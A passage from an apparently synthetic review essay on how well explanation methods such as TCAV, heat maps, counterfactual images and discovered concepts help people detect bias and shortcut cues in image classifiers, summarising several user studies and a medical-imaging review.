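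They are almost as critical of TCAV, and it did fail to measure how biased each network was. The network with an accuracy gap of 3.7 points had a larger TCAV gap than the one with an accuracy gap of 25.9. But TCAV was better at detecting whether a network was biased at all than their conclusion suggests, because the TCAV gap was small for the balanced network and large for the other four. The two gaps also need not agree, because sensitivity to gender and unequal error rates are different kinds of bias.

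In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, the separate scores for "man" were 100 for doctors, as expected, but surprisingly also 98 for nurses. A tester who looked only at the nurse scores might have concluded that the network associated nurses with men. Possibly the concept raised both logits but raised the doctor logit more. The scores would not show this difference because they count only the signs of the changes, not their sizes.

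The concept pictures also caused problems. Cropped portraits from a standard face collection worked badly because the test pictures showed whole bodies. The replacements came from an image search and showed mostly white people, which raised the scores of both gender concepts for volleyball players in a second experiment. Tong and Kagal conclude that collecting good concept pictures takes about as much work as collecting labelled pictures for an ordinary audit.

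Xing and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in 2026 with edited pictures. They trained detectors of fluid around the lungs at ten levels of bias, varying how strongly the X-ray's view predicted fluid. They then switched the view in each test picture and compared the change in the prediction with the change after a random alteration made without an image generator. They report that this revealed a reliance on the view that could not be seen from accuracy. They also used edited pictures to retrain detectors, then tested these with a different generator so that a detector could not pass by learning the first generator's quirks. Jung and colleagues did not use a second generator in their test on faces.

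### Predicting the model and finding the cue

Another way to test whether people understand a model is to have them predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 1,150 people and six kinds of heat map. Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps, and repeated both steps twice with further examples.

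One model separated huskies from wolves partly by whether the background was snow or grass. The model had misclassified half of the pictures, so people could not predict its answers just by recognizing the animals. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heat maps predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Some heat maps also helped with a model that told two families of leaves apart, but none helped with a model that confused kit foxes and red foxes.

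Colin and colleagues found that heat maps were less useful when the marked regions looked alike in the two classes. When a map marks the background, people can easily tell snow from grass, but a map that marks a fox's ear doesn't show what about the ear mattered. A concept test could in principle show this, but the researchers tested only heat maps.

Sixt and colleagues did include concepts, and asked people directly which cues a model relied on. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also arranged the training pictures so that colour and block shape hinted at which animal was shown. They then changed one property at a time to find out what the model had learned. Moving the legs changed 42% of the model's answers, while changing the colour altered 7% and changing the block shape 4%. Changing the background altered 3%,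 but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

In one study, 240 people were assigned to one of three displays and asked whether each of five properties was relevant. After exclusions, 192 sets of answers remained.

| Display | All five properties | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by the model's output | 81% | 59% | 96% |
| Counterfactual images | 85% | 82% | 79% |
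| Automatically discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 19% |

People who saw concepts did worse than chance. People did about as well with a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model had classified them, as with counterfactual images, and the grid takes almost no work to make. The counterfactual images revealed the colour bias better, but they also changed the background slightly, and some people took this as evidence that the background mattered.

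This is a serious negative result for methods that discover concepts without naming them. Each concept was a row of pictures with a highlighted region. The region usually covered the whole animal, so people could not tell whether the colour, the blocks or the pose was responsible. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), and more strongly correlated ones might have helped. The result does not extend to TCAV, which would have given people a score for the word "red".

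Some participants also reasoned badly about partial biases. They decided that colour could not matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of them missed the colour bias, whichever display they saw. A training example with a cue that is right 70% of the time might prevent this mistake.

### What people want a model to notice

Someone who correctly sees which cue a model uses may still not object to it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each trespasser was in danger. The explanation for each verdict was five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way.

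The researchers varied what these pictures had in common with the original. If all five showed a person at the same distance from the tracks, the AI had presumably used distance. If they all had the same background, it had presumably used that, even though the background was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures raised doubts about whether the AI would cope with new scenes.

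Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The difference for the background was not significant. Forty of the 59 people showed almost no preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred a varied one. When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. An AI that ignored the distance and relied on the background would therefore have received higher ratings for doing so.

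Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than how well the AI had done, considering only the features that matter for danger and ignoring the background. If so, they might have objected to the background if asked about it. The participants were also novices, and railway experts or AI developers might judge differently. But bias would usually be harder to spot in real cases, because a model might respond to sunny weather or rural scenes in general, with no exact repetition to notice.

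Other recent studies provide less evidence about whether people can find a bias, because they tell participants too much beforehand. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates pictures that a classifier scores highly and has a language model write a report on the classifier's biases. People gave reports on two-class age classifiers an average of 4.0 out of 5, but they already knew how the training data was biased, so they were judging whether a report matched what they had been told. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explains to people that such models take shortcuts, gives the example of wolves and snow, and then asks them to mark concepts that a model should not use.

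Studies of trust avoid this problem only if trust falls when a model is biased. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of 818 non-experts, reports that participants with a better understanding of the explanations of biased models trusted those models less. But *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that the way a designer presents an explanation can win support for a discriminatory model. Participants in that study judged candidates for a law exam. Neither study was specifically about images.

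There is even less evidence from doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias in their design. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant. The comparison also measures whether explanations improve diagnosis, not whether they help doctors notice a biased model. A doctor could benefit from an AI without noticing that it relies on which scanner took the image.

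The railway study is another reason for reviewers to write down which cues are legitimate before they see any results. If they judge each concept separately, they have to decide whether the background is a legitimate cue, which they can ignore when they give only an overall rating.
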